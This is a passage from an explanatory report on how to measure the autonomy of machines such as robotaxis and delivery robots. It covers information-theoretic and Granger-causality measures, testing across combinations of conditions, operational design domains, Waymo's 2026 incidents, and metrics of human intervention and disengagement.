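Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, turned the idea into a formula. Let Sₙ be the system's state at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Their measure for a system that cannot influence its environment is

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

This is the extra information that the system's present state gives about its next state when the environment's recent history is already known. If a system has full control of its environment, they drop the environment from the formula and use

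A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

The formulas give odd results for household objects. The table gives the results in bits for a clock, a thermostat and a lamp. The clock shows one of twelve hours and moves forward once an hour. The thermostat switches at exactly 20 °C, is on half the time, and keeps its state from one reading to the next 90% of the time. A person presses the lamp's button at random in half of all steps, and each press toggles the lamp. The environment's history is limited to the present step, so the measure is A₀.

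| System and surroundings | Information from the surroundings alone | A₀ | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, with only the weather around it | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Same clock, beside another showing the same time | 3.58 | 0 | 3.58 |
| Thermostat, with the room's temperature | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Push-button lamp, with the person's presses | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The clock scores highest because its present reading determines the next one, regardless of anything outside it. Its score of 3.58 bits is log₂ 12, the uncertainty of a reading with twelve equally likely values. The thermostat has no autonomy under A₀ because the temperature determines what it does. Coverage would rank the thermostat above the clock.

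Hanging a second clock on the wall reduces A₀ from 3.58 to 0, although neither clock affects the other. The second clock's reading predicts the first one's, so the formula attributes the whole pattern to the environment. Bertschinger and colleagues recognise that observation alone can leave it unclear whether the system or its environment caused a correlation, and they define a causal version of the measure for cases where the links between the two are known. In practice this means intervening, as in the perturbation test, but here to measure a rival idea of autonomy. If someone turns back the hands of the first clock and the second keeps time, the second does not depend on the first.

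The lamp is a harder case because it scores 1 bit on A₀, above the thermostat, although a person controls it entirely. Predicting whether it will be on requires knowing both its present state and whether somebody has pressed the button, and neither helps alone. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that such combined effects remain a problem, because they can't be credited to the system or the environment separately. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) divides the information further into four parts: what only the system's state supplies, what only the environment supplies, what either could supply, and what only the two together supply. A₀ includes the part that needs both, which is where the lamp gets its bit. A* includes the part that either could supply, which is why the clock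 keeps its 3.58 bits beside its twin. Of the four cases in the table, only the clock without a twin has any information that its own state alone supplies.

### Seth's measure

Neuroscientist Anil Seth arrived at a similar measure from Granger causality, a statistical method in which one series of data "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, asks how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future, compared with predictions from outside variables only. The analyst fits two regressions. One predicts the variable from the past of its surroundings and leaves errors with variance V₁. The other adds the variable's own past and leaves errors with variance V₂. The score, which Seth calls G-autonomy, is

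G = ln(V₁ / V₂)

If the variable's own past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, G is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it makes no difference, G is 0.

A heater whose output rises in proportion to how far the room is below 20 °C, with small random errors, has a G of 0, because its own past output adds nothing to a prediction made from past temperatures. If the position of a clock's pendulum has a variance of 100 mm², V₁ is also 100, because the weather does not help to predict the position. The pendulum's last two positions predict the next one almost perfectly, leaving a V₂ of, say, 0.01. G is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If the prediction had no error, G would be infinite.

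The two approaches are closely related. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality and transfer entropy, its counterpart in information theory, are equivalent when the variables are normally distributed. By the same algebra, the regression that cut the variance from 4 to 1 corresponds to 1 bit of the kind that Aₘ measures. Seth's version can mislead when the variables are not normally distributed, because the usual regressions fit straight lines. A thermostat that switches abruptly from off to on does not follow a straight line, so its own past may seem to help with prediction only because the regression fits badly.

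According to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), a variable that has G-autonomy loses it when an exact copy joins the variables around it, though the pair is still autonomous when treated as one unit. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that neither A* nor the version of A that takes the environment into account falls when the analyst moves variables from the environment into the system. An analyst who wants a higher score can therefore draw a larger boundary, just as with help from people.

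### What these measures respond to

People who use these measures have noticed that clocks score high. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, discuss a tape player, which does not respond to a musician who plays along with it. Its own history predicts its output better than anything else could, so a measure of self-determination puts it near the top. One solution is a rule that a completely predictable system is not autonomous. Bertschinger and colleagues go further and require that an adaptive system be able to pursue different objectives in the same environment. Bown and Martin doubt that such rules would exclude every non-autonomous system that scores high, because a tape can hold an enormous variety of music.

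Their other answer is to choose different variables. If the analyst records which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing and how loud it is, the operator's actions predict all three. How autonomous a driverless car looks also depends on the time scale. The passenger's actions do not predict the car's speed from second to second, but the destinations the passenger enters predict very well where the car will be from hour to hour. At that longer scale, the car looks no more autonomous than an ordinary one. A grader should use the finer scale, because choosing a destination only sets the goal.

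The measures detect memory more reliably than anything else. Bertschinger (2009), in a summary also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy, measured this way, and memory. Albantakis's path-following agents support this. A version of Aₘ that used the last four sensor readings was close to zero for agents whose turn symbols had fixed meanings, and about 1 bit for agents facing symbols that changed meaning. Albantakis suggests that in the two-symbol condition, the bit is probably the memory of which symbol meant left. The ordinary mutual information between sensors and movements was lowest in that condition, because an agent that uses its memory depends less on what it is currently sensing. A measure of only the link between present input and present action would therefore give such an agent a lower score.

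A simple household thermostat has the same property to a small degree. Between 19 and 21 °C it leaves the heating on or off, as it was before, so the present temperature alone does not determine its action. If the room is in that band half the time, and the heating is equally likely to be on or off when it is, A₀ is 0.5 bits. Including earlier temperatures lowers this towards 0, because they show whether the room entered the band from above or below.

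### Whether the two views conflict

For a system with a fixed number of states they do conflict, and Krakauer and colleagues give the exact terms:

I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

The left side is the total information that the system and its surroundings together give about the system's next state. The right side splits this into the surroundings' contribution and the system's own, A₀. A device that is either on or off has at most 1 bit in total, so the more the surroundings contribute, the less its own state can. A device with more states can have more of both. For example, a thermostat that switches with the temperature and also remembers whether the family is on holiday can get 1 bit from the room and 1 bit from its memory.

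Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. While the temperature outside swings between −5 and 15 °C, a house with a working thermostat stays between 19 and 21 °C. The temperature inside is largely independent of the weather because the heater's output changes with the weather. Similarly, the speed of a car using the cruise control described earlier barely changes on a hill only because the throttle opens. In these cases, emancipation from the environment describes the quantity the system is meant to control, and responsiveness describes the actions that keep it steady. A grader who records both will find that they tend to rise together.

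Autonomy still has different meanings, and no measurement removes that difference. Boden (2008) warned readers not to expect all the clarifications of the concept to be equivalent, or even consistent, in an introduction to the journal issue on autonomy in which Bertschinger and colleagues published their proposal. Someone who wants to know whether a simulated organism governs itself has good reason to ask how far its own state fixes its future. For grading machines, coverage is the better measure, because a running clock, a tape player and a push-button lamp can all outscore a working thermostat on the scale of self-determination unless a special rule excludes them.

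Memory should still count toward the grade, and the inventory can include it without a separate formula. If a cyclist passes behind a parked van, the required response is to leave room for the cyclist to reappear. No sensor registers the cyclist behind the van, so a car that reacts only to its present readings fails the row, while one that remembers the cyclist can pass. Ingel and colleagues divided information into parts and found that some parts correlated strongly with how their trained agents behaved when the researchers disturbed the agents' observations. Agents that had learned a repeating sequence could draw on memory when their observations became unreliable.

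## Measuring the range of conditions in which a system works

A car that responds correctly to all inputs on a dry afternoon may respond wrongly to many of them in a snowstorm. After the input inventory, the grader therefore measures the range of conditions in which the system can do its whole task. The grader names the factors that vary, such as place, weather, light and traffic, and divides each into a few values. A condition cell is a combination of one value from each factor. The grader tests the system in the cells against the performance threshold and reports which cells it passes. Condition coverage is the share of listed cells that the system passes.

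For a fictional robotaxi, the factors might look like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Place | Residential streets, city centre, freeway, car park |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Light | Day, low sun, night with street lamps, night without |
| Traffic | None, light, heavy, stop-and-go |
| State of the road | Normal, road works, closed lane, traffic lights out |

Five factors with four values each make 4⁵, or 1,024, cells. The grader can delete the few that never occur, such as those that combine a freeway with failed traffic lights. A trial is one trip, and the car fails it by crashing, breaking a traffic law, blocking the road or not arriving. The threshold is a failure rate below 1%. The next table gives invented results for 16 of the cells, all by day, in light traffic and on roads in their normal state.

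| Place | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential streets | Pass | Pass | Pass | Untested |
| City centre | Pass | Pass | Fail | Untested |
| Freeway | Pass | Pass | Fail | Untested |
| Car park | Pass | Pass | Pass | Untested |

The car passes 10 cells and fails 2, and nobody has tested the other 4. A maker who left snow off the list could advertise 10 out of 12, or 83%. On the full list, the car is known to work in 10 cells out of 16 (63%) and might work in as many as 14 (88%). The numbers of passed, failed and untested cells all belong in the report, along with the table, because a buyer in Denver can't tell from a percentage that the untested cells are the snowy ones.

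The choice of cells affects the percentage, as the choice of rows does in an inventory. A new cell is justified only if there is reason to expect a different success rate in it. Waymo's cars can drive in heavy rain, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), but the company may pause its service when rain is intense or flash floods are possible. A single cell for "rain" would hide that limit. Twenty cells for different temperatures on dry days would probably all give the same result and outweigh the other cells in the percentage.

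### How many trials a cell needs

If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the grader needs a run so long that a system failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

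That takes 299 trials per cell without a failure, or about 300. For 1,024 cells, the total is about 307,000 trials. At ten minutes per trial, one car would have to drive day and night for nearly six years. A threshold of 0.1% would take about ten times as long.

Even a good system can fail such a test. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. After a failure, the grader can therefore run more trials, because 473 trials with one failure, or 628 with two, support the same claim as 299 with none. A system can also pass by luck. A car that failed exactly 1% of the time in every cell would still pass about 51 of the 1,024 cells, so a passing cell surrounded by failing ones needs a second test.

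The formula assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the cell. Three hundred laps of the same wet street on the same evening are closer to one trial than to 300. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that repeating a test shows how much a system's behaviour varies, but not how it behaves across the situations it could meet. Trials within a cell should therefore be run on different streets and days.

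Results also apply only to the software version tested. If an update might change how the car behaves in rain, the earlier rain trials become weak evidence, and the grader has to rerun at least some of them.

### Testing some cells and inferring the rest

Real machines face far more than five factors. The Pentagon guidebook lists ten for weather alone, including humidity, wind, sun angle and visibility, which make 1,024 combinations with just two values each. It then adds terrain, background clutter, the actions of an adversary and the number of teammates, and estimates billions to trillions of combinations in total. Thirty yes-or-no factors are enough to produce a billion combinations, and forty produce a trillion.

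A billion cells are too many to test, so testers sample them. The guidebook uses "coverage" to mean the range of conditions in which people understand the system, whether or not it performs well in them. A car that was tested thoroughly and failed everywhere would therefore have high coverage. For grading, condition coverage should count only the cells that the system passes.

One way to sample assumes that most failures come from a single factor or from two acting together. With five factors of four values each, 16 well-chosen cells can include every pair of values, such as snow with darkness or heavy traffic with a closed lane. At 300 trials per cell, this reduces the total from 307,000 trials to 4,800. But those 16 cells contain only 160 of the 640 combinations of three values, so the tests have a three in four chance of missing a failure that occurs only in snow, at night and on a freeway.

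Test plans miss some combinations of conditions because one of the conditions isn't on the list of factors to test. In an incident last May, described in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Waymo car recognised a police officer's hand signal and stopped at a junction. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. The car might have passed many tests with an officer in plain view. A plan that covers all pairs would have included a hand signal with a blocked view only if somebody had listed a blocked view as a factor.

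Testers can also draw trials at random, in proportion to how often each condition comes up in service. A run of 299 successes then supports a claim about the service as a whole, which is what most passengers care about, but it proves little about rare conditions. A condition that comes up in 1 trip out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the test, so a car that fails in it every time could still succeed in all 299 trials.

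More driving is of limited help in measuring a system's range of conditions, because it mostly adds evidence about common ones. In September, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. That is strong evidence about safety in those cities but almost none about safety in snow. The figure also leaves out trips that ended with a stranded car and nobody hurt.

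A pooled failure rate can hide a high failure rate in one cell, even a well-known one. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Between 1 October and 9 November, 11 of them entered closed freeway lanes. If the May rate still held, that is 11 failures in about 400,000 encounters, or 1 in about 36,000. But if only 1,000 of those encounters involved a closed freeway lane, the failure rate in that cell would be 1.1%, which misses the threshold.

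Testers can find where a system's ability ends by starting in conditions it handles and making one factor harder until it fails. To find the heaviest rain a car can manage between 0 and 64 mm an hour, to the nearest millimetre, they can halve the interval six times instead of testing 64 amounts. Halving works only if increasing the factor always makes the task harder. This isn't true of light, since a low sun shining into a camera may cause more trouble than either noon or midnight.

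For some machines, equations can predict performance in conditions that haven't been tested. Engineers can calculate from the physics of the engine and the slope that the cruise-control car can't hold 20 m/s in fourth gear on a 7-degree hill, without driving it there. The Department of Defense notes that machine-learning components may have no such model, and that some systems are sensitive to small changes in conditions. A neural network that recognises traffic cones in light rain and in heavy rain will probably recognise them in moderate rain, but that is still a guess.

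Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, although a simulated puddle may not behave like a real one. The grader can test a few combinations of conditions both in simulation and in the real world, then rely on the simulator only for factors where the results agree.

### The operational design domain and the driving levels

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker says it is designed to work. It lists the cells that the maker expects the system to pass. It may include road types, speeds, weather and hours, and it usually includes a map. Waymo's map for Northern California, on file with the state's utilities commission (CPUC), uses a lighter shade for an extension that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025.

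The approved area can be much bigger than the area in service. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the commission also approved the extension in August 2026. The approvals cover Sacramento and all of Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, but Waymo said it would not launch everywhere at once. A map of the approved area shows only where the cars are allowed to drive, so a grader who wants evidence of where the system works has to look at where the cars have driven and how well.

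A system may fail in cells inside its domain, which is dangerous because the maker will send it there, or pass in cells outside the domain, where its ability goes unused. The grader should not measure success as a share of the domain. After one of its cars drove into a flood in April, Waymo's interim remedy was to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. That was sensible, and it probably raised the share of the domain that the cars could handle, but it didn't make any car better at dealing with water. The grader can tell whether the range has grown only by using the same list of cells for every machine and every date.

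The domain also forms part of SAE's driving levels, which the society sets out in a standard called J3016.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over if it cannot continue | Limits on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | None apply |
| 1 | Person, with help on steering or speed | Person | Yes |
| 2 | System steers and sets the speed while a person watches the road | Person | Yes |
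| 3 | System | Person, when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | No |

At level 4 the system needs no human fallback inside its domain. If it can't go on, it has to bring the car to a stable stop by itself, a state that SAE calls a minimal risk condition. Level 5 has the same requirement without the limits on the domain, though the standard makes allowances for conditions that no human driver could manage, such as a white-out or a flooded road. Waiting out a flood therefore doesn't disqualify a robotaxi from level 5, but being limited to a fixed service area does.

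The number of cells passed shows how much two level 4 services can differ. A shuttle that drives one short loop through a business park, by day and in dry weather, and a robotaxi that serves a whole city are both at level 4 if they need nobody on board to take over. Of the 1,024 cells on the list, the shuttle might pass 3 and the robotaxi 400. A car that could drive everywhere except on one type of mountain road would also be at level 4.

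### A robotaxi's domain in 2026

Waymo is the obvious example, since the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls it the "virtually undisputed leader" among robotaxi companies. In May, Electrek (2026) reported that Waymo's service covered more than 1,400 square miles in 11 American cities. The largest area was Phoenix, at an estimated 315 square miles. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five of its markets. By early November it was operating in 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The table describes the service in late November.

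| Factor | Where the cars carried passengers | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Service areas in 15 US cities | Everywhere else, and Los Angeles International Airport |
| Type of road | Surface streets | Freeways, in every state |
| Hours | Day and night | No general limit |
| Weather | Dry weather and heavy rain | Intense rain or likely floods, with snow still under test |

The service area that companies publish is a poor measure of the range of conditions their cars can handle. Waymo serves 315 square miles in Phoenix, about 13 times the 24 it serves in Las Vegas, but nobody would claim that its cars in Phoenix cope with 13 times as many conditions. Adding a suburb much like the last one increases the area without adding to the list of passed cells. Learning to deal with closed freeway lanes might not change the area, but it could turn every cell that combines a freeway with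 a closed lane from a fail to a pass.

The description of a service also needs a date. A table of Waymo's operating conditions for early May would have included freeways. Waymo stopped using them later that month to improve its cars' behaviour around construction, returned to them, and withdrew again in November. In May it also suspended service in six southern cities because of floods. None of these changes affected its SAE level.

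The evidence for the freeway cells is now mixed. Waymo carried passengers on freeways for months, so its cars handled many ordinary trips there. The cars failed in the closed-lane cells. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because cars had entered closed lanes. California will reconsider its freeway ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Those tests could supply the missing trials if the grader counts every time a specialist had to step in.

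### Rating how hard a condition is

So far every cell counts the same, although a clear road at noon is easier to drive than an icy one at night. How much extra weight a hard cell should get is part of choosing the ranking, but any weighting needs a way to identify the hard cells.

Huang and colleagues proposed a general formula, the solution ratio. It divides the number of choices open to a robot by the number of correct ones, meaning those that serve its task:

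solution ratio = possible choices / correct choices

Suppose a robot can set off in any of 20 directions. In the middle of a flat field all 20 work, so the ratio of available directions to workable ones is 20/20, or 1. At the edge of a marsh only 2 lead to firm ground, so the ratio is 20/2, or 10. If no direction works, the ratio is infinite. If the robot has broken down and has no choices, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The ratio is the reciprocal of the chance that a random choice works, which in the marsh is 1 in 10.

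The formula's weakness is that few machines choose at random. Huang and colleagues themselves compare a railway with a tunnel through rubble. Each offers only one way forward, which is the correct one, so both score 1, although the tunnel is far harder to get through. A freeway with one of its four lanes closed scores 4/3, because three of the four choices are correct. That is barely above the score for an empty field, yet Waymo's cars went wrong at closed lanes. The difficulty was in recognising which lane was closed, which the ratio doesn't measure.

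Adding up the scores for a journey makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues suggest a cumulative score over separate areas, but don't settle how big an area should be. If cumulative means a sum, ten flat fields that score 1 each total 10, the same as the marsh. Dividing them into twenty smaller fields would raise the total to 20.

To fix the first problem, Huang and colleagues add a scale of difficulty to the ratio. It runs from open ground, through places that need some perception and planning, to gaps with hardly any clearance, and finally to what a vehicle physically cannot do. A bridge 5% wider than the vehicle is their example of hardly any clearance. The same bridge can have different ratings for different machines, because its difficulty depends on the machine's body. On a bridge 3 metres wide, a truck 2.9 metres wide has about 3% to spare and gets the second-hardest rating, a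 truck 3.2 metres wide cannot cross, and a robot half a metre wide can cross easily.

Molina makes the same point about sensors, computers and motors: an environment is more complex for a machine whose sensors are noisy, whose processor is slow or whose movements are imprecise. Fog that blocks a camera's view may have little effect on a radar. A grader should therefore describe cells in physical units, such as a 3-metre bridge, 20 mm of rain an hour or visibility of 50 metres, rather than with words like "narrow" and "poor". If a cell is labelled "narrow bridge", meaning narrow for the vehicle, the truck and the small robot can both pass it by crossing bridges of very different widths. That might be a fair test of steering, but it doesn't help compare where the two machines can go.

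Physical descriptions also have gaps. Huang and colleagues include clay in their list of soil types but acknowledge that the label leaves out a good deal, since clay that is easy to cross when dry can be impassable for a light vehicle after hard rain. Listing soil and weather separately can hide this difficulty, which arises only when the two combine.

Rating a cell's difficulty by how machines perform in it avoids most of these problems. If eight of the ten delivery robots in a comparison fail in a cell, the cell is hard for delivery robots, whatever its solution ratio. The rating depends on which machines were compared, so it needs updating as machines improve, and it can't be used for a cell where no machine has been tested.

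### Conditions nobody listed

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers. Some Waymo cars reached junctions with dead traffic lights, switched on their hazard lights and stopped abruptly, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Others stopped in the middle of a junction, and drivers had to steer around them.

The list for the fictional robotaxi has a value for traffic lights that are out, so a car could have passed that cell by handling such junctions one at a time. A city-wide power cut is a different condition because it puts out many lights at once, and all the cars in the area have to deal with them on the same evening. The calculation of 299 trials treats failures as independent, but a power cut can stop a hundred cars for one reason. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported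 that at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city in April 2026. To find such failures, the grader needs some trials that test the whole fleet together.

No list can be complete, but the grader can estimate how much is missing. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the kinds of event that have turned up exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is roughly

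(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

Suppose a robotaxi company logs 2,000 unusual events in a year, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind, such as a loose horse, a film set or a collapsed crane. Dividing 40 by 2,000 gives an estimate that about 2% of the next unusual events will be of a kind not yet on the list. This estimate depends on how finely the company sorts events into kinds. It also holds only while the future resembles the past, so the company has to start the count again when its cars move from Phoenix to Denver.

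The best sources of new cells are logs, accident reports, recall notices and disengagement reports, in which companies record when a test driver had to take over. Each new cell should go on the list for every machine in the comparison, including those that have never failed there. Otherwise a company that reports its failures honestly ends up with a longer and harder list than one that does not report them.

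### Noticing the edge of the domain

A car can easily stay within a fixed service area by checking its position against a map. Other limits depend on conditions that change within minutes. If a domain excludes flooded roads or closed lanes, the car has to detect them or receive a warning in time.

Excluding a condition from a system's domain on paper is not always enough to keep the system out of it. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. On 6 November the company narrowed the domain to keep cars away from such closures, but on 9 November three more cars drove into one. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

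Detecting the condition is not enough either. In April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected a stretch of flooded road that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down, kept going, and ended up in Salado Creek. A test of the boundary should therefore start the system inside its domain and change the conditions until it is outside, for example by sending it towards a closed lane or by wetting the road more and more. The grader then records which of these happened:

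- the system noticed and stopped somewhere safe;
- it noticed but carried on, or stopped somewhere dangerous;
- it did not notice.

The test should include where the car stops, because a stationary car can also do harm. CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* that during heavy rain on 18 November, a Waymo car blocked traffic at a flooded junction near the Panhandle park and another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Both had stopped, but neither had reached anything like a minimal risk condition.

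Small error rates add up over many trips. Suppose a car leaves its domain on 1 trip in 2,000 and fails to detect this 1 time in 20. Then on 1 trip in 40,000, the car continues outside its domain without detecting it. A service that makes 400,000 trips a week would have ten such trips a week. Most of them would end safely, so the company might not hear of them.

The opposite mistake is stopping when nothing is wrong. A car that pulled over at every puddle would never drive into a flood, but it would be of little use in a rainy city. As with false responses to inputs, the grader should use the same settings to measure how often the system stops unnecessarily and how often it fails to stop when conditions move outside its range. If a stopped car then needs a person to tell it what to do or to drive it away, the grader should count that help as real-time human input.

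## Measuring how much human input a system needs

If a remote employee tells a stopped robotaxi which lane to take, the car has received real-time human input, even if it does all the steering. It should get no credit for handling that situation by itself. Input coverage and condition coverage measure autonomy only where the system worked without such help, so the grader has to record any help during the same tests, for each combination of input and condition.

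Most logs record every time a person stepped in as an intervention, whether or not the task required it. They also omit the times when the machine needed help and nobody gave it.

### Counting help and timing it

*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) recommends measuring how much work a robot makes for its operator by the number of interventions per unit of time. It counts only unplanned interactions as interventions, and suggests recording how long each takes and whether it succeeds. Huang and colleagues use the ratio of human intervention time to mission time, which runs from nearly 0% to 100%.

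These measures can rank the same machines in opposite orders. Here are two fictional delivery robots, each of which makes 40 deliveries in a ten-hour day:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 2 |
| Average length of each | 30 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Interventions per hour | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the day spent intervening | 1.7% | 15% |
| Deliveries completed without help | 50% | 95% |

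Robot A needs help ten times as often as robot B, but robot B takes up nine times as much of a person's day. A company deciding how many operators to hire needs to know how many minutes of help the robot takes. If it wants to send the robot somewhere without a radio signal, it needs to know how many times the robot asks for help, because a single unanswered request would strand it.

Steinfeld and colleagues say that a system designed to be fully autonomous is only 80% effective if a person has to intervene 20% of the time. For robot A, the same calculation gives 98% if we count minutes and 50% if we count deliveries, so a percentage of this kind should be given with its unit.

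A measure of human input should record time spent watching separately from time spent intervening. A test driver who watches the road for eight hours and takes over once, for ten seconds, intervenes for 0.03% of the shift but is on duty for all of it.

### The share of the plan that people make

Huang and colleagues also list a "ratio of human planning time / mission time", but describe it as the portion of the mission plan that people generate in advance, which is a different quantity. Steinfeld and colleagues give the example of an operator who spends five minutes entering a navigation plan, after which the robot drives for an hour. The ratio of operator time to robot time is 1 to 12, or about 8%, but if the operator chose every turn, people generated 100% of the plan.

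The grader counts planning during the run as real-time input and notes planning before the run separately, as preparation. If a route has 20 legs and a person redraws 3 of them while the robot is driving, people made 15% of the plan in real time. This share is easy to calculate for routes, which divide into legs, but much harder for a task such as searching a collapsed building, where nobody can say how many decisions the plan contains.

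### How long a robot can be left alone

Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The *Autonomy* chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction uses it as a working definition of a mobile robot's autonomy, and Steinfeld and colleagues recommend it as a general measure.

To find a robot's neglect tolerance, the tester leaves it alone and times how long its performance takes to fall below a threshold. Suppose a search robot has covered 95% of the ground it should have covered after 10 minutes alone, 80% after 20 minutes and 55% after 30. Its neglect tolerance is about 22 minutes with a threshold of 75% and about 13 minutes with a threshold of 90%.

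Unlike a log of interventions, a measurement of neglect tolerance does not depend on how nervous the operator is, because the tester deliberately withholds help. But leaving an unproven car alone on a public road until it fails would be irresponsible, so this test belongs on a closed track or in a simulator.

The figure also helps with staffing. If a robot runs for 55 minutes alone and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person could in principle look after 60 / 5 = 12 of them. Steinfeld and colleagues call the number of similar robots that one person can control effectively "fan-out". Twelve is the best case, because it assumes that the robots never need help at the same time.

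Steinfeld and colleagues warn that neglect tolerance depends on the difficulty of the task, the ability of the robot, the interface and the user. A robot may score badly because its operator has a poor screen and needs several minutes to understand what has gone wrong. Two robots' scores are comparable only if the same operators test both robots on the same task with equally good controls.

### Who has the authority to decide

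In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea robots, published a ten-step scale of how a person and a computer can share a decision. It is still the best-known scale of its kind.

| Step | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
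| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Acts once it has approval | Approves each action |
| 6 | Acts after a delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Learns what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Acts, and ignores the person | Nothing |

A machine needs less real-time human input as it moves from step 1 to step 7, and none from step 7 to step 10. Steps 7 to 10 differ only in how much the person finds out. A grader who scores a machine at step 10 above one at step 7 is therefore rewarding it for keeping people uninformed, not for the inputs or conditions it can handle.

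The scale also describes how the person and the system share control, not how much input the person gives. At step 6, a person might veto one action a year or a hundred a day.

The *Autonomy* chapter reports a criticism by Miller and Parasuraman, who argue that such scales suit individual subtasks better than whole jobs, and that a single number for a whole job is an average. A drone that controls its own altitude at step 10 but leaves the choice of target to a person at step 1 averages 5.5, which describes neither function. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has a similar scale for software, with five user roles from operator to observer.

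Huang and colleagues grade authority by the kind of instruction the operator gives. At the highest level, the operator assigns a mission. At lower levels, the operator sets goals, tasks or a route, and at the lowest, controls the motors directly. It is useful to label each intervention in a log with its level, because "take the next street" and "turn the wheel 10 degrees left" are both interventions, but the second leaves much less to the machine.

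### Meakin's ratio

Meakin (2021), in *Quantifying Turing*, set out to measure autonomy in a way that allows comparison between systems. The method extends the framework of Huang and colleagues. Pittman reproduces the part that concerns human input, which starts from this ratio:

independence = (environmental changes − supervisor interactions) / environmental changes

If a robot meets 200 changes in its environment and its supervisor interacts with it 10 times, the ratio is (200 − 10) / 200 = 0.95. Unlike a count of interactions per hour, the ratio partly accounts for how eventful the surroundings are. Ten interactions in an hour with only 20 changes would give 0.5.

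The score then depends on what the grader counts as a change. Suppose the grader adds 200 trivial changes, such as passing clouds and falling leaves, that the robot doesn't need to respond to. The ratio rises to (400 − 10) / 400 = 0.975. The robot hasn't changed, but it now gets the same score as if it had needed 5 interactions instead of 10 over the original 200 changes.

Counting only the events in the input inventory that call for a response solves most of this problem. If only 50 of the 200 changes called for a response, the ratio would be 0.8.

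The score has other weaknesses. A two-second confirmation counts the same as an hour-long rescue. If a supervisor interacts 12 times over 10 changes, the score is −0.2. If nothing changes and nobody interacts, the ratio is 0/0 and the score is undefined.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public record of human intervention comes from California. Since 2014 the state has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their "disengagements" every year, meaning the times a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers December 2024 to November 2025.

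The pressure group Consumer Watchdog published figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles...*.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

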